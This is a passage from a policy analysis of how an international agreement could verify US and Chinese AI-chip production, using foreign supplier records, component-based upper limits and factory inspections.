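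Others doubted that upgrading the status of national production would increase participation much. UNIDIR says many governments have little capacity to collect data even on their transfers, and some have no procedure for it. The upgrade would not give them more staff, so it probably wouldn't bring in more reports. But that is a weak reason to excuse countries that produce arms. A country with no arms industry could enter a zero, and a government that runs large weapons programs already has officials who know how many weapons it ordered.

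Disputes over other subjects made agreement even harder. In 1997 Egypt would not accept wider weapon categories unless the register also covered weapons of mass destruction, and South Africa and others wanted to add light weapons. Neither demand concerned national production, but the dispute blocked changes that most of the group had seemed ready to accept. The group that met in 2000 approved its report unanimously. If other groups also required unanimity, a single large producer could have stopped the upgrade, though the experts did not identify who opposed it in their accounts of the discussions.

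### How well the comparison fits AI chips

The register was never meant to catch cheating. The experts of 2000 described it as a way of building confidence between states, not as "a control mechanism". It has no inspectors, and states are free to file nothing. Its poor matching rates are therefore weak evidence of what a binding agreement on AI chips could achieve.

A legal duty seems to increase reporting. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, obliges its members to report their exports and imports. By late August 2022 it had received 63 reports for the previous year, compared with 40 for the register, even though just over half of the UN's members belong to the treaty. The treaty also lets members keep their reports from the public, and 22 of the 63 did so. UNIDIR's figures don't show how much of the difference came from the legal duty and how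 much from the option of confidentiality.

But a duty to report national production has also failed. An inter-American convention on weapons purchases requires its members to notify each other of major weapons they acquire, whether imported or made at home. The United States signed but never ratified it. By 2020 the convention had 17 members, and Wezeman and colleagues found no public record that any of them had reported an acquisition since 2015.

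States have disclosed more in private. The 57 participants in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange unpublished figures every year on part of their holdings and purchases of major weapons. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to give each other confidential figures on AI chips than to publish them. But SIPRI can catch omissions from the arms register by comparing the reports with other public sources, and outside researchers could not check a confidential declaration this way.

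Importers of AI chips should be easier to check than importers of arms because there are so few chipmakers. In the arms trade, 20 countries account for 98% of international transfers, according to a SIPRI estimate that UNIDIR cites. But with fewer suppliers, the loss of one report would leave a much larger gap.

That report could easily be Taiwan's. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN does not ask it for data. When the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan in its report, China protested and then withdrew from the register in 1998. France had avoided the dispute by leaving Taiwan out of its reports, although its deliveries there, including 24 Mirage fighters, made up an estimated 62% of French arms exports in 1997. Chalmers and Greene advised suppliers to omit Taiwan too if that was necessary to keep China in the register. China later returned, and it was among the nine large exporters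 that reported for 2018. An agreement on AI chips could not leave Taiwan out, because it would lose TSMC's records.

The UN arms register remained useful to many countries without figures on national production, because they mainly wanted to know what their neighbors were buying. By contrast, an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI chips would make little sense if it ignored the chips each country makes for itself. Each government would have a strong reason to insist on the other's production figures, and might have to supply its own in return, but neither could check those figures against an exporter's report.

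## The case that foreign suppliers can still check a producer state

A state that makes its own AI chips may still buy parts for them abroad. In the earlier invented example, a producer state made 1,000,000 chips and declared 950,000 without contradicting any foreign record. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of HBM, and the state buys all its memory from South Korea. The Korean companies would report selling it at least 8 million stacks. The declared chips would account for only 7.6 million, so the state would have to explain the other 400,000.

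Few producer states host every step of chipmaking, so nearly all import something they need. The United States depends on Taiwan and South Korea, and Taiwan needs Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. Even China, which comes closest to a complete supply chain, relies on imported machines.

### Why a narrow supply chain would help

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that few companies make the hardware. A verifier using supplier reports would therefore have few companies to ask. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, go further, saying that this concentration makes monitoring chip production feasible. They point out that TSMC's advanced packaging has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would include a supplier's refusal to hand over its customers'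 records.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that relies on the same concentration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They think the supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, but acknowledge that China has an emerging one of its own.

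They also make the bolder claim that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through "traceable channels at some point in the supply chain". They propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server sellers such as Dell and Supermicro. Each country's own authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors might check only samples.

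This is plausible for the United States. An American agency that wanted 50,000 AI chips would almost certainly buy them from a company like Nvidia, which would order the dies from TSMC. But the records that name the agency would belong to Nvidia or Dell, which are American companies. TSMC would know only that it had made the dies for Nvidia. Its records could help show that Nvidia had more chips made than the United States declared, but not who had the extra ones. For a Chinese program that bought from Huawei, all the records might be in China. Scher and colleagues give no example of anyone tracing a classified purchase this way, and say only that the records would provide "some assurance".

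The US government can already use foreign suppliers to check an American company's claims. Under a January 2026 rule, a company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify that the sale won't delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity that would have served them. BIS can confirm the certification by any method it considers appropriate. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the US think tank IFP, points out that Nvidia can't see how TSMC and the memory companies divide their capacity among other customers, and suggests questions that BIS could put to those suppliers directly. But in this case a government is checking one of its own companies, whereas under a treaty the suppliers would have to give the same kind of information to a foreign rival of their customer's government.

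### Who could report on whom

The table lists the foreign records that would be most useful for checking the United States and China if an agreement required companies to share them.

| Who would report | State it could help check | What the record would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: TSMC, on dies | United States | Wafers or dies made for each US designer, by design and date | How many became working chips, or who bought those chips |
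| Taiwan: TSMC, on packaging | United States | Finished chips delivered to each designer or its server assemblers | Final buyers, or chips that another company packaged |
| South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung | United States; also China, mainly for past deliveries | HBM stacks shipped, by type and buyer | Which chips the stacks went into, or how many are still in storage |
| Netherlands: ASML | China; also fabs in the United States | Lithography machines delivered, by type and fab | How many wafers the machines processed, or for which products |
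| Taiwan: TSMC, on past deliveries | China | Dies that reached Huawei through other buyers, once investigators identify those buyers | How many Huawei packaged, spoiled or stored |
| United States: Nvidia and AMD | China | Finished chips sold under export licenses | Smuggled chips, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Under an agreement that relied on foreign suppliers' records, Beijing would for now learn more about the United States than Washington would about China. TSMC and the Korean memory companies could each have records of the same Nvidia chip. For a new Huawei chip with a die from SMIC and Huawei's own memory, the main foreign record might be of a lithography machine sold years earlier.

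The American records also have gaps. IFP notes that TSMC's plant in Arizona makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. TSMC's head office can count these dies, but foreign customs offices will not record them unless they leave the United States for packaging. IFP's industry sources say that Amkor, an American company, has packaged most of the H200s for China. If Amkor packaged chips for American buyers too, those chips would not appear in TSMC's packaging records. Any memory from Micron would also come from an American company, although customs offices in Taiwan and Japan could record the stacks that it ships from there.

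### How to set an upper limit on output

No single record in the table gives the number of finished chips, but together they can set an upper limit. An AI chip needs dies, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. IFP uses this reasoning to estimate how many American chips each H200 made for China would displace. A verifier could use it to test a declaration:

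finished chips ≤ the smallest of:

- good dies ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of chips that the packaging lines can complete

Suppose a producer state declares that it made 170,000 chips last year, each with two dies and eight stacks of memory. Its foreign suppliers report supplying it with 10,000 wafers, each with 60 dies, and 1.6 million stacks. If 70% of the dies work, the state has 420,000 good dies, enough for 210,000 chips. The memory is enough for 200,000. If the packaging lines could handle more than 200,000 chips, the memory sets the limit, and the state has up to 30,000 chips to explain.

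The share of dies that work, known as the yield, makes a large difference to the result.

| Yield | Limit from dies | Limit from memory | Lower limit | Chips to explain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
| 70% | 210,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| 80% | 240,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |

Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical yield range for advanced manufacturing, with lower yields for larger dies. At those yields, the dies in this example would be enough for at most 150,000 to 255,000 chips. Each percentage point of yield changes that limit by 3,000 chips, so a state that wanted to hide chips would have a reason to understate its yield. TSMC could help test the state's claim if it had made the dies, but if the state's own fab had made them, the yield figures would also come from the state.

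This excuse is weaker for the limit from memory, because manufacturers can test the dies before they attach the memory. Some chips still fail in packaging, which ruins both the dies and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% survive the more mature version of TSMC's packaging process. In the example, this would lower the limit from 200,000 to between 190,000 and 198,000, and the state would still have 20,000 to 28,000 chips to explain.

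The unexplained chips may not exist, because the state may have bought memory that it hasn't used yet. It could then show inspectors 240,000 stacks in a warehouse, enough for 30,000 chips. If it declared 230,000 chips, more than the reported memory allows, it would probably have another supplier that hadn't reported.

Counting parts also catches chips that were made but never sold. In April 2025, new US restrictions left Nvidia with a large stock of H20s, a weaker chip designed for China. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion that Nvidia wrote off by the estimated cost of making each chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports. A verifier who counted only sales would have missed all of these chips, but suppliers would have had records of the dies, memory and packaging used to make them.

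### Why memory usually gives a tighter limit than dies

Many other products use the same kinds of wafer as AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Its more detailed analysis gives slightly lower shares of about 90% of HBM, 87% of TSMC's packaging and 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers. Apple alone probably used more of the most advanced wafers than all four designers together. If a verifier knew only TSMC's total wafer output, its upper limit on AI chip production would be about eight to ten times too high. To give a tighter limit, TSMC would have to report wafers by customer and design. Total HBM output is more informative because so little HBM goes into other products.

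The scarcest part can change within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging around the start of 2025, but only about 85% later in the year, after TSMC expanded. It also estimates that their share of the memory rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Memory records alone would have given a fairly loose limit on American output in 2024, so an agreement should require records of all three inputs. The yearly estimates are more reliable than the quarterly ones.

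HBM sales in the last quarter of 2024 suggest that this kind of accounting can also reveal something about China. Epoch AI couldn't attribute 36% of the HBM sold that quarter, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent Chinese companies about 7 million stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the unexplained share fell to 15%.

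The leftover amount alone could not have identified the buyers. Epoch AI warns that this amount also includes purchases by smaller designers, unused supply, inventory and errors in the estimates. Samsung's shipping records would resolve much of this uncertainty, since they would give the number of stacks and the customers' names.

### What makes the limit less useful

If a state stockpiles parts, its chip output in a given year need not match its imports that year. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks of memory, so the 7 million stacks shipped in December 2024 would be enough for 1.75 million chips. If Huawei had the dies, it could finish those chips years later without creating any new foreign record. The verifier would have to count every part ever delivered, subtract those used in declared chips, and inspect whatever the state said was still in storage. Even this total would no longer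 limit output once the state could make the part itself.

Chips still in production cause a smaller problem of the same kind. Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a chip about eight weeks before the chip is sold. A state that finishes 170,000 chips a year would have about 26,000 chips at this stage at any time. In the example above, these unfinished chips could account for most of the first year's gap of up to 30,000 chips. The following year's figures would be a better test, because those chips should have appeared in a declaration by then. The delay is harder to estimate for dies, and Epoch AI assumes ten weeks in one analysis and sixteen in another.

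The same part can also go into different chips. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, but an H200 needs six and a B200 needs eight. A shipment of 1.2 million stacks is enough for 200,000 H200s or 150,000 B200s. By IFP's figures, the B200s, though fewer, would have about 1.7 times the total computing performance. TSMC's records would help tell the two chips apart, since they use different dies. But the records wouldn't separate the H200 from the older H100, which has the same die and less memory.

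Chip designs change quickly enough to make last year's conversion from memory to chips wrong. Epoch AI lists 192 gigabytes of memory for a B200 and 288 for its successor, the B300. If South Korea reported only the total capacity of the memory it sold, 28.8 million gigabytes could mean 150,000 B200s or 100,000 B300s. A verifier could also be wrong by a factor of two by confusing two meanings of "chip". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies. Each package contains two dies, so Epoch AI takes this to mean 3 million chips as buyers would count them.

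Machine sales give the loosest limit, because a machine's output depends on how the fab uses it. In an invented example, a lithography machine prints 150 wafer layers an hour and each wafer needs 15, so the machine can complete ten wafers an hour. That is about 70,000 wafers a year if it runs 80% of the time, but about 44,000 if it runs half the time. At 21 chips per wafer, as in the example with a 70% yield, the difference is about 550,000 chips from one machine. The fab might also use the machine for phone processors and make no AI chips. This difficulty applies to China, where machine sales may be the main foreign record of new production.

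### Where the finished chips went

Even a perfect record of parts would show only the maximum number of chips Nvidia could make worldwide, not which country has them. To find how many stayed in the United States, a verifier has to subtract those that went elsewhere.

Suppose the parts limit American designers to 5 million chips in a year, and importer states confirm that they received 1.2 million. The United States could then have at most 3.8 million of that year's chips. If it declares 3.5 million, it has up to 300,000 to explain. But a friendly government could hide that gap by overstating its imports by 300,000, even though importers normally have a reason to understate what they hold. Inspectors would therefore need to see the chips at their destination.

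Smuggling distorts the sum in another way. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Nvidia's suppliers may have recorded every part of those chips correctly, and Nvidia may have recorded a sale it made in good faith to a company in another country. The chips would then be counted in that country instead of China, even though the total for parts was correct.

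Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's survey of data centers had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips. The survey covered only large sites that researchers could find through public sources, so a government with better access should be able to locate many more.

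A chain of custody would connect the parts to the finished chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which companies document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. Scher and colleagues would require states to list their chips by location and, where possible, serial number, to update the list at least every 90 days, and to give two weeks' notice before moving any. If the packaging company had recorded the serial numbers of 200,000 chips and the state listed only 170,000, the state would have to account for the other 30,000 by serial number, and it couldn't count the same scrapped chips again the next year.

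Such a system would work best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went directly into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But that search would have to cover the millions of chips already sold, including the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular owner.

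## Whether foreign suppliers are independent of the state they would check

South Korean memory records could expose a false American declaration only if Washington couldn't get them changed. Washington might be able to influence suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan, because both countries rely on American military support and their chip companies rely on American technology. China has less influence over the suppliers that could report on it, but it might suspect them of exaggerating how many chips it has.

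### What the Pax Silica countries have promised each other

Most of the foreign suppliers come from countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply chain for AI. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands signed in June 2026. Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026, according to Lin (2026) in *Lai*.

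Pax Silica's founding declaration calls for members to coordinate how they enforce their own rules for keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*). Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026. It defines sensitive technology partly by the military or intelligence advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from it, and calls the signatories "aligned partners" (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). It doesn't name China, but when reporters asked about it the day after the signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). VOA reported that the US State Department had said when it launched Pax Silica that the group wasn't meant to isolate any one country.

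Neither declaration requires a member to help the United States hide chips. Signatures on the founding declaration are non-binding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. The San Francisco signatories agreed to set up working groups, but the five groups were still proposals when members discussed possible deliverables for the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

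A passage in the San Francisco Declaration could still hinder supplier reports. It calls for protecting the digital platforms that coordinate AI supply chains and lists "unauthorized exposure of the data flowing through them" among the dangers. Giving Chinese officials shipping records might count as such exposure, so an agreement that relied on these records would need each supplier's government to authorize their release.

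### How far American rules reach

The United States has more direct influence over foreign suppliers through its export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can fall under US controls if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that the Commerce Department extended the rule in 2020 to any company using such technology to make chips for Huawei. In 2024 the department widened the rule again to cover more chips and chipmaking machines, and its new controls on high-bandwidth memory reached South Korean companies operating in China.

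These controls limit where a company may send its goods, but they don't let the US government order TSMC to give an inspector false figures. Still, advanced fabs can't easily do without American equipment and software, so a supplier would think hard before refusing an American request.

Washington can also demand information. A rule it issued in January 2025 requires fabs such as TSMC to vet the companies that order advanced chips from them and report on those customers to the Commerce Department. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a researcher at the US think tank, says the rule makes fabs the main collectors of this information. The rule is a working system of supplier reports, but the reports go to the United States to support its own export controls.

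China would have particular reason to worry that American officials could see TSMC's figures before the United States filed its declaration, and adjust the declaration to match. They could do this even if TSMC reported honestly, as long as they knew which chips appeared in foreign records and which did not. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring the United States to finalize its declaration before suppliers send their records, and requiring suppliers to send those records to the inspectors and Washington at the same time.

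### Who would file Taiwan's reports

Taiwan would have the hardest time refusing the United States, which is its main arms supplier and the only country that might plausibly defend it against a Chinese attack. A Taiwanese government that exposed a secret American computing program would risk that support and help China. Even without pressure from Washington, it might prefer that the United States kept its lead over China in AI.

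Taiwan also has no seat at the UN, so an agreement run by a UN body would need a special arrangement to get TSMC's records. There are precedents. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, and it takes part in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, as Chinese Taipei, although China belongs to both. The International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites after Taiwan lost its place there in the early 1970s, under an agreement that also included the United States.

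The nuclear arrangement would be a poor model for AI chips if it meant that the United States passed on Taiwan's reports, because the United States could then edit the reports meant to check it. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and might ask to pass on the reports itself, which would create the same problem for TSMC's records on Huawei. TSMC could instead report directly to the inspectors as a company. Neither government would then have to recognize Taiwan as a state, and neither would handle the figures before the inspectors received them. Taiwan's government could still put pressure on TSMC, but the inspectors would no longer depend on that government alone for the reports.

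### What allies have to lose

American allies don't always do what Washington wants. According to SemiAnalysis, when the United States tightens controls on chipmaking machines, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the gap to stockpile equipment. Samsung used a similar gap at the end of 2024 to rush memory to Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis puts Samsung's total direct deliveries to China at 11.4 million stacks. It also says that several key Japanese equipment suppliers make well over 40% of their revenue in China.

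The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives commercial reasons for joining: keeping the country's leading role in the chip sector, attracting investment and creating jobs. The government's dispute with Washington over ASML was still unresolved when it signed. Tighter limits on ASML's sales would cost the Netherlands money, so it has a reason to resist them.

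But an ally that resists a sales ban might still agree to falsify a report. Samsung earned more by shipping the memory than it would have by holding it back, but it would lose no sales by leaving 400,000 stacks out of a confidential report to inspectors. Commercial interest gives a supplier a reason to report truthfully only if the supplier expects to be harmed by lying, for example through prosecution, lost customers or Chinese retaliation.

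China can retaliate against South Korean suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix both own chip plants there, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing has used antitrust reviews and limits on rare earth magnet exports to pressure foreign governments and companies. The United States also has influence over these plants. In September 2025 it announced that it would remove them from a program that let them receive some American equipment without individual licenses. A South Korean company would therefore have reasons to fear both countries, which makes it a better source than TSMC, though still not a neutral one.

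### What would make the records credible to China

A lie is harder to arrange when several suppliers have to take part. Suppose the United States wants to hide 50,000 B200s, each with two dies and eight stacks of memory. If TSMC leaves 100,000 dies out of its report but the Korean companies report all their memory, 400,000 stacks have no matching chips. The United States would have to persuade suppliers in both Taiwan and South Korea to leave out matching amounts, and from different years, since dies and memory go into production at different times.

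China would still have to believe that two American allies wouldn't cooperate. Inspectors could help by examining the original invoices, packing lists and factory logs behind the totals, for shipments they chose themselves, and comparing them with records from airlines and customs offices. Changing hundreds of routine documents that different companies had created months earlier would be much harder than changing one total. The inspectors would need to come from countries that China trusted, and the suppliers would want protection for their trade secrets.

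China could also check part of the American figures against its own companies' sales. Innolight, a Chinese manufacturer, is a major supplier of the optical modules that connect AI chips in American data centers. The number of modules per chip varies widely between networks, so Innolight's sales would give only a rough idea of how many chips the United States had installed. But Beijing could get this information without relying on an American ally.

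Washington would find foreign records about China more persuasive, because neither TSMC nor ASML has much reason to help China hide chips. A Taiwanese or American company would be more likely to overstate its past deliveries to Huawei than to understate them, which would leave China to account for chips it had never made. China would need a right to see the shipping documents behind the claim, and inspectors should not treat the supplier's total as proof of a violation.

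### The buyer that TSMC did not know

TSMC's dealings with Huawei show how an honest supplier's report can mislead. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the Canadian research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a TSMC die, despite the US ban on supplying Huawei. TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design, the same article reports. Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

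TSMC presumably knew exactly how many dies it had shipped and to what address, but published estimates differ.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Officials quoted by CSIS | More than 2 million | Ascend 910B dies that TSMC made and Huawei holds |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 2.9 million | Ascend dies that Huawei received |
| IFP | Over 3 million | Dies that TSMC made for Chinese companies' AI work, only some in breach of US rules |

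The officials' figure probably has the best basis, because they may have had access to the US investigation. But CSIS was cautious about it in the report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, and its later *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says only that Huawei "allegedly" obtained that many.

The figures are compatible, since "more than 2 million" is a minimum. IFP also says that Huawei bought over two million through shell companies, and uses three million for Chinese companies generally. This difference in scope doesn't fully explain the gap, because SemiAnalysis attributes nearly all of the larger number to Huawei and, according to an article on the website 3DTested, the analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million. The safest conclusion is that Huawei received at least two million dies and possibly close to three million.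 That would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses.

TSMC's mistake about its customer might not have affected a national count. Sophgo is in China, so a report that sorted dies by country would have correctly counted its orders toward China's total. The error would have been serious if the front company had been in Singapore, because the dies would have counted toward Singapore's total instead.

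A front company can also mislead a fab about the product. CSIS notes that fabs had trouble detecting when customers misstated a chip's performance. If an agreement required TSMC to report only dies that customers described as AI products, a false description could leave millions of AI dies out of the reports. It would be safer to require reports on every large die made with an advanced process, whatever the customer said it was for.

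Memory can also be shipped under a false description. SemiAnalysis alleges that two intermediaries, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, sent HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work, from which buyers could recover the memory. A Korean supplier's report would have listed a sale to an intermediary, and customs forms would have listed chips.

The United States could use the same methods. An American agency could set up a design company in Canada, order 100,000 dies and have the finished chips shipped to a data center in Virginia. TSMC would honestly report a Canadian customer. Huawei's orders reached at least two million dies before a teardown revealed them, so an order one-twentieth that size could easily escape notice. To catch it, inspectors would have to check who owned each customer and where its chips ended up.

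Finished chips also reach the wrong country. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Feith, a former US official, was arguing for tighter export controls in Senate testimony, but the estimate comes from independent analysts. He also describes a US indictment alleging a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

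### Production that moves to the United States

A country has less need to pressure foreign suppliers once their factories are on its territory. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary is an American company with American staff. The US government could give it a classified order and forbid it to tell anyone, including managers in Taiwan.

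The main gaps in American chip production in 2026 are packaging and memory. Amkor began building a packaging plant in Arizona in 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028. TSMC also plans to package chips in Arizona. If these plants open on schedule, an AI chip could go from blank wafer to data center without its die leaving the United States.

HBM would then be the main foreign part. SK Hynix plans to open an HBM plant in Indiana in 2028, but the plant will stack and package memory, and the company can keep making the wafers in South Korea. Korean customs would record wafers instead of finished stacks. An inspector could still use those records to set an upper limit on the plant's output, but the limit would be less precise because the inspector would have to estimate how many memory dies were faulty and how many went into each stack.

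Micron could close this gap. It is building memory fabs in Idaho and has said that it will bring HBM packaging to the United States. A government that wanted to hide 50,000 chips could reserve American-made dies and Micron's memory for them and use Korean memory in the chips it declared. The hidden chips would need 400,000 stacks, a small part of Micron's output. Foreign records would therefore become unreliable for detecting small amounts of cheating well before the United States could meet its own demand for memory.

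Government policy is speeding up the move of production to the United States. In January 2026, Taiwan promised to help the United States establish industrial parks and industry clusters, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. More domestic production makes Washington less exposed to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but it also leaves a Chinese verifier with fewer records from outside the United States.

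### What China now makes at home

China has gone further toward replacing foreign suppliers, but its output is much smaller. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The firm expects the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

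If these were shares of a million chips, foreign sellers would have records of 340,000 for 2025 and 210,000 for 2026. The real numbers may differ, since a share of the server market isn't necessarily the same share of chips. The projection is also for China's domestic market, so it wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing could choose to reverse part of the fall. The Korea Times reports that it has let a few companies buy H200s but capped the quantities because it wants them to buy Chinese chips.

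Huawei's parts increasingly come from China too. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies within nine months. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with about 665 for the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC, unlike TSMC, struggles to make large ones without faults. With SMIC making the dies, TSMC would have no production of them to report.

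Memory held China back for longer. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and expected them to run out by the end of 2025. It forecast that the Chinese memory company CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the same chips. SemiAnalysis was urging Washington to tighten its controls when it made these forecasts. They are also harder to apply because Huawei uses its own memory in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI lists 128 gigabytes of it in the 950PR version. A memory shortage would limit China's chip output, but it wouldn't give a foreign verifier a number to check.

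China still imports many of its chipmaking machines. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also says that some ASML machines China can legally buy are able to make dies as advanced as those in Huawei's Ascend chips. But Huawei has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. Whenever a Chinese machine replaces an imported one, one of the few remaining foreign records of new capacity is lost.

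Tighter export controls could remove them faster. A US bill called the MATCH Act would push Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more of their machine sales to China, and The Korea Times reports that the bill is more likely to become law now that it is part of a defense bill in the Senate. The controls may well slow China's chip production. But a company that no longer sells to China has no new sales to report, and if it also stops servicing its old machines there, it loses its best chance of learning whether they still run. The United States would have to decide whether slowing China's chip production was worth losing that information.

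China's low output makes these gaps less serious for now. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. On these figures, even if China hid every AI chip Huawei made that year, they would equal only about 1–2% of American production, though that is still more than most countries hold. The gaps would matter more if China's output grew or if the agreement set a low limit on both countries.

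### Which records would last

The changes affect each entry in the earlier table of suppliers differently.

| Foreign record | State it helps check | What makes it less useful | What it could still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, on dies | United States | Production in Arizona | Dies made in Taiwan, and Arizona dies that go abroad for packaging |
| TSMC, on packaging | United States | New packaging plants in Arizona | Chips finished in Taiwan |
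| SK Hynix and Samsung, on HBM | United States | Micron's American plants, and stacking in Indiana | Korean memory, shipped as stacks or wafers |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, on HBM | China | Export controls and Huawei's own memory | Past deliveries, mostly from before 2025 |
| ASML | China | Chinese machines and possible new US limits | Roughly how much a fab could make, while imported machines run |
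| TSMC, on past deliveries | China | Huawei using up its stockpile | The most chips Huawei could have made with TSMC dies |
| Nvidia and AMD | China | Chinese chips and Beijing's caps on purchases | Legal sales, about a fifth of the market in 2026 |

Foreign suppliers could still limit most new US chip production through about 2028, because the United States needs Asian packaging and memory. After that, Korean memory suppliers' records would probably remain the most useful, but they would cover only chips that used Korean memory. TSMC's Arizona figures might stay accurate for ordinary commercial orders but omit classified ones. Throughout, China would have to accept records from American allies, so the agreement would need inspectors with access to the original documents in at least two countries.

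For China, foreign records are already more useful for past years than for new production. Records of TSMC's and Samsung's deliveries could help establish how many chips Huawei had made by 2026. Those records will stay valid, but they will cover a smaller share of the total with each year of domestic production. Nvidia's sales records cover new imports for as long as Beijing allows them. For new Ascend chips, a verifier would have little except records of chipmaking machine sales. These could remain relevant for many years if China keeps using imported machines, but they can't be used to count chips.

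## The case for counting chips at the factory

Inspectors could count new chips at the factory when those chips leave no useful record abroad. Without that count, every later check depends on the producer state's own list of chips. In the earlier invented example, a state made 1,000,000 chips and declared 950,000. An inspector could spend years checking declared serial numbers, and find each chip in the data center named in the declaration, without ever coming across the other 50,000.

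Proposals for AI agreements differ on how close inspectors should get to the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six would track chips through production, but only three would have inspectors visit fabs. They don't count the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues among the three, although it has an article on monitoring production, so the difference partly reflects how they classified the proposals. Under that article, an international body would follow every new chip from the fab through testing, packaging and server assembly to installation in a declared data center. It would also monitor the plants that make HBM. Any plant it couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the methods to an unwritten annex, but the other proposals and ordinary factory practice suggest what they might be.

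### From wafers to serial numbers

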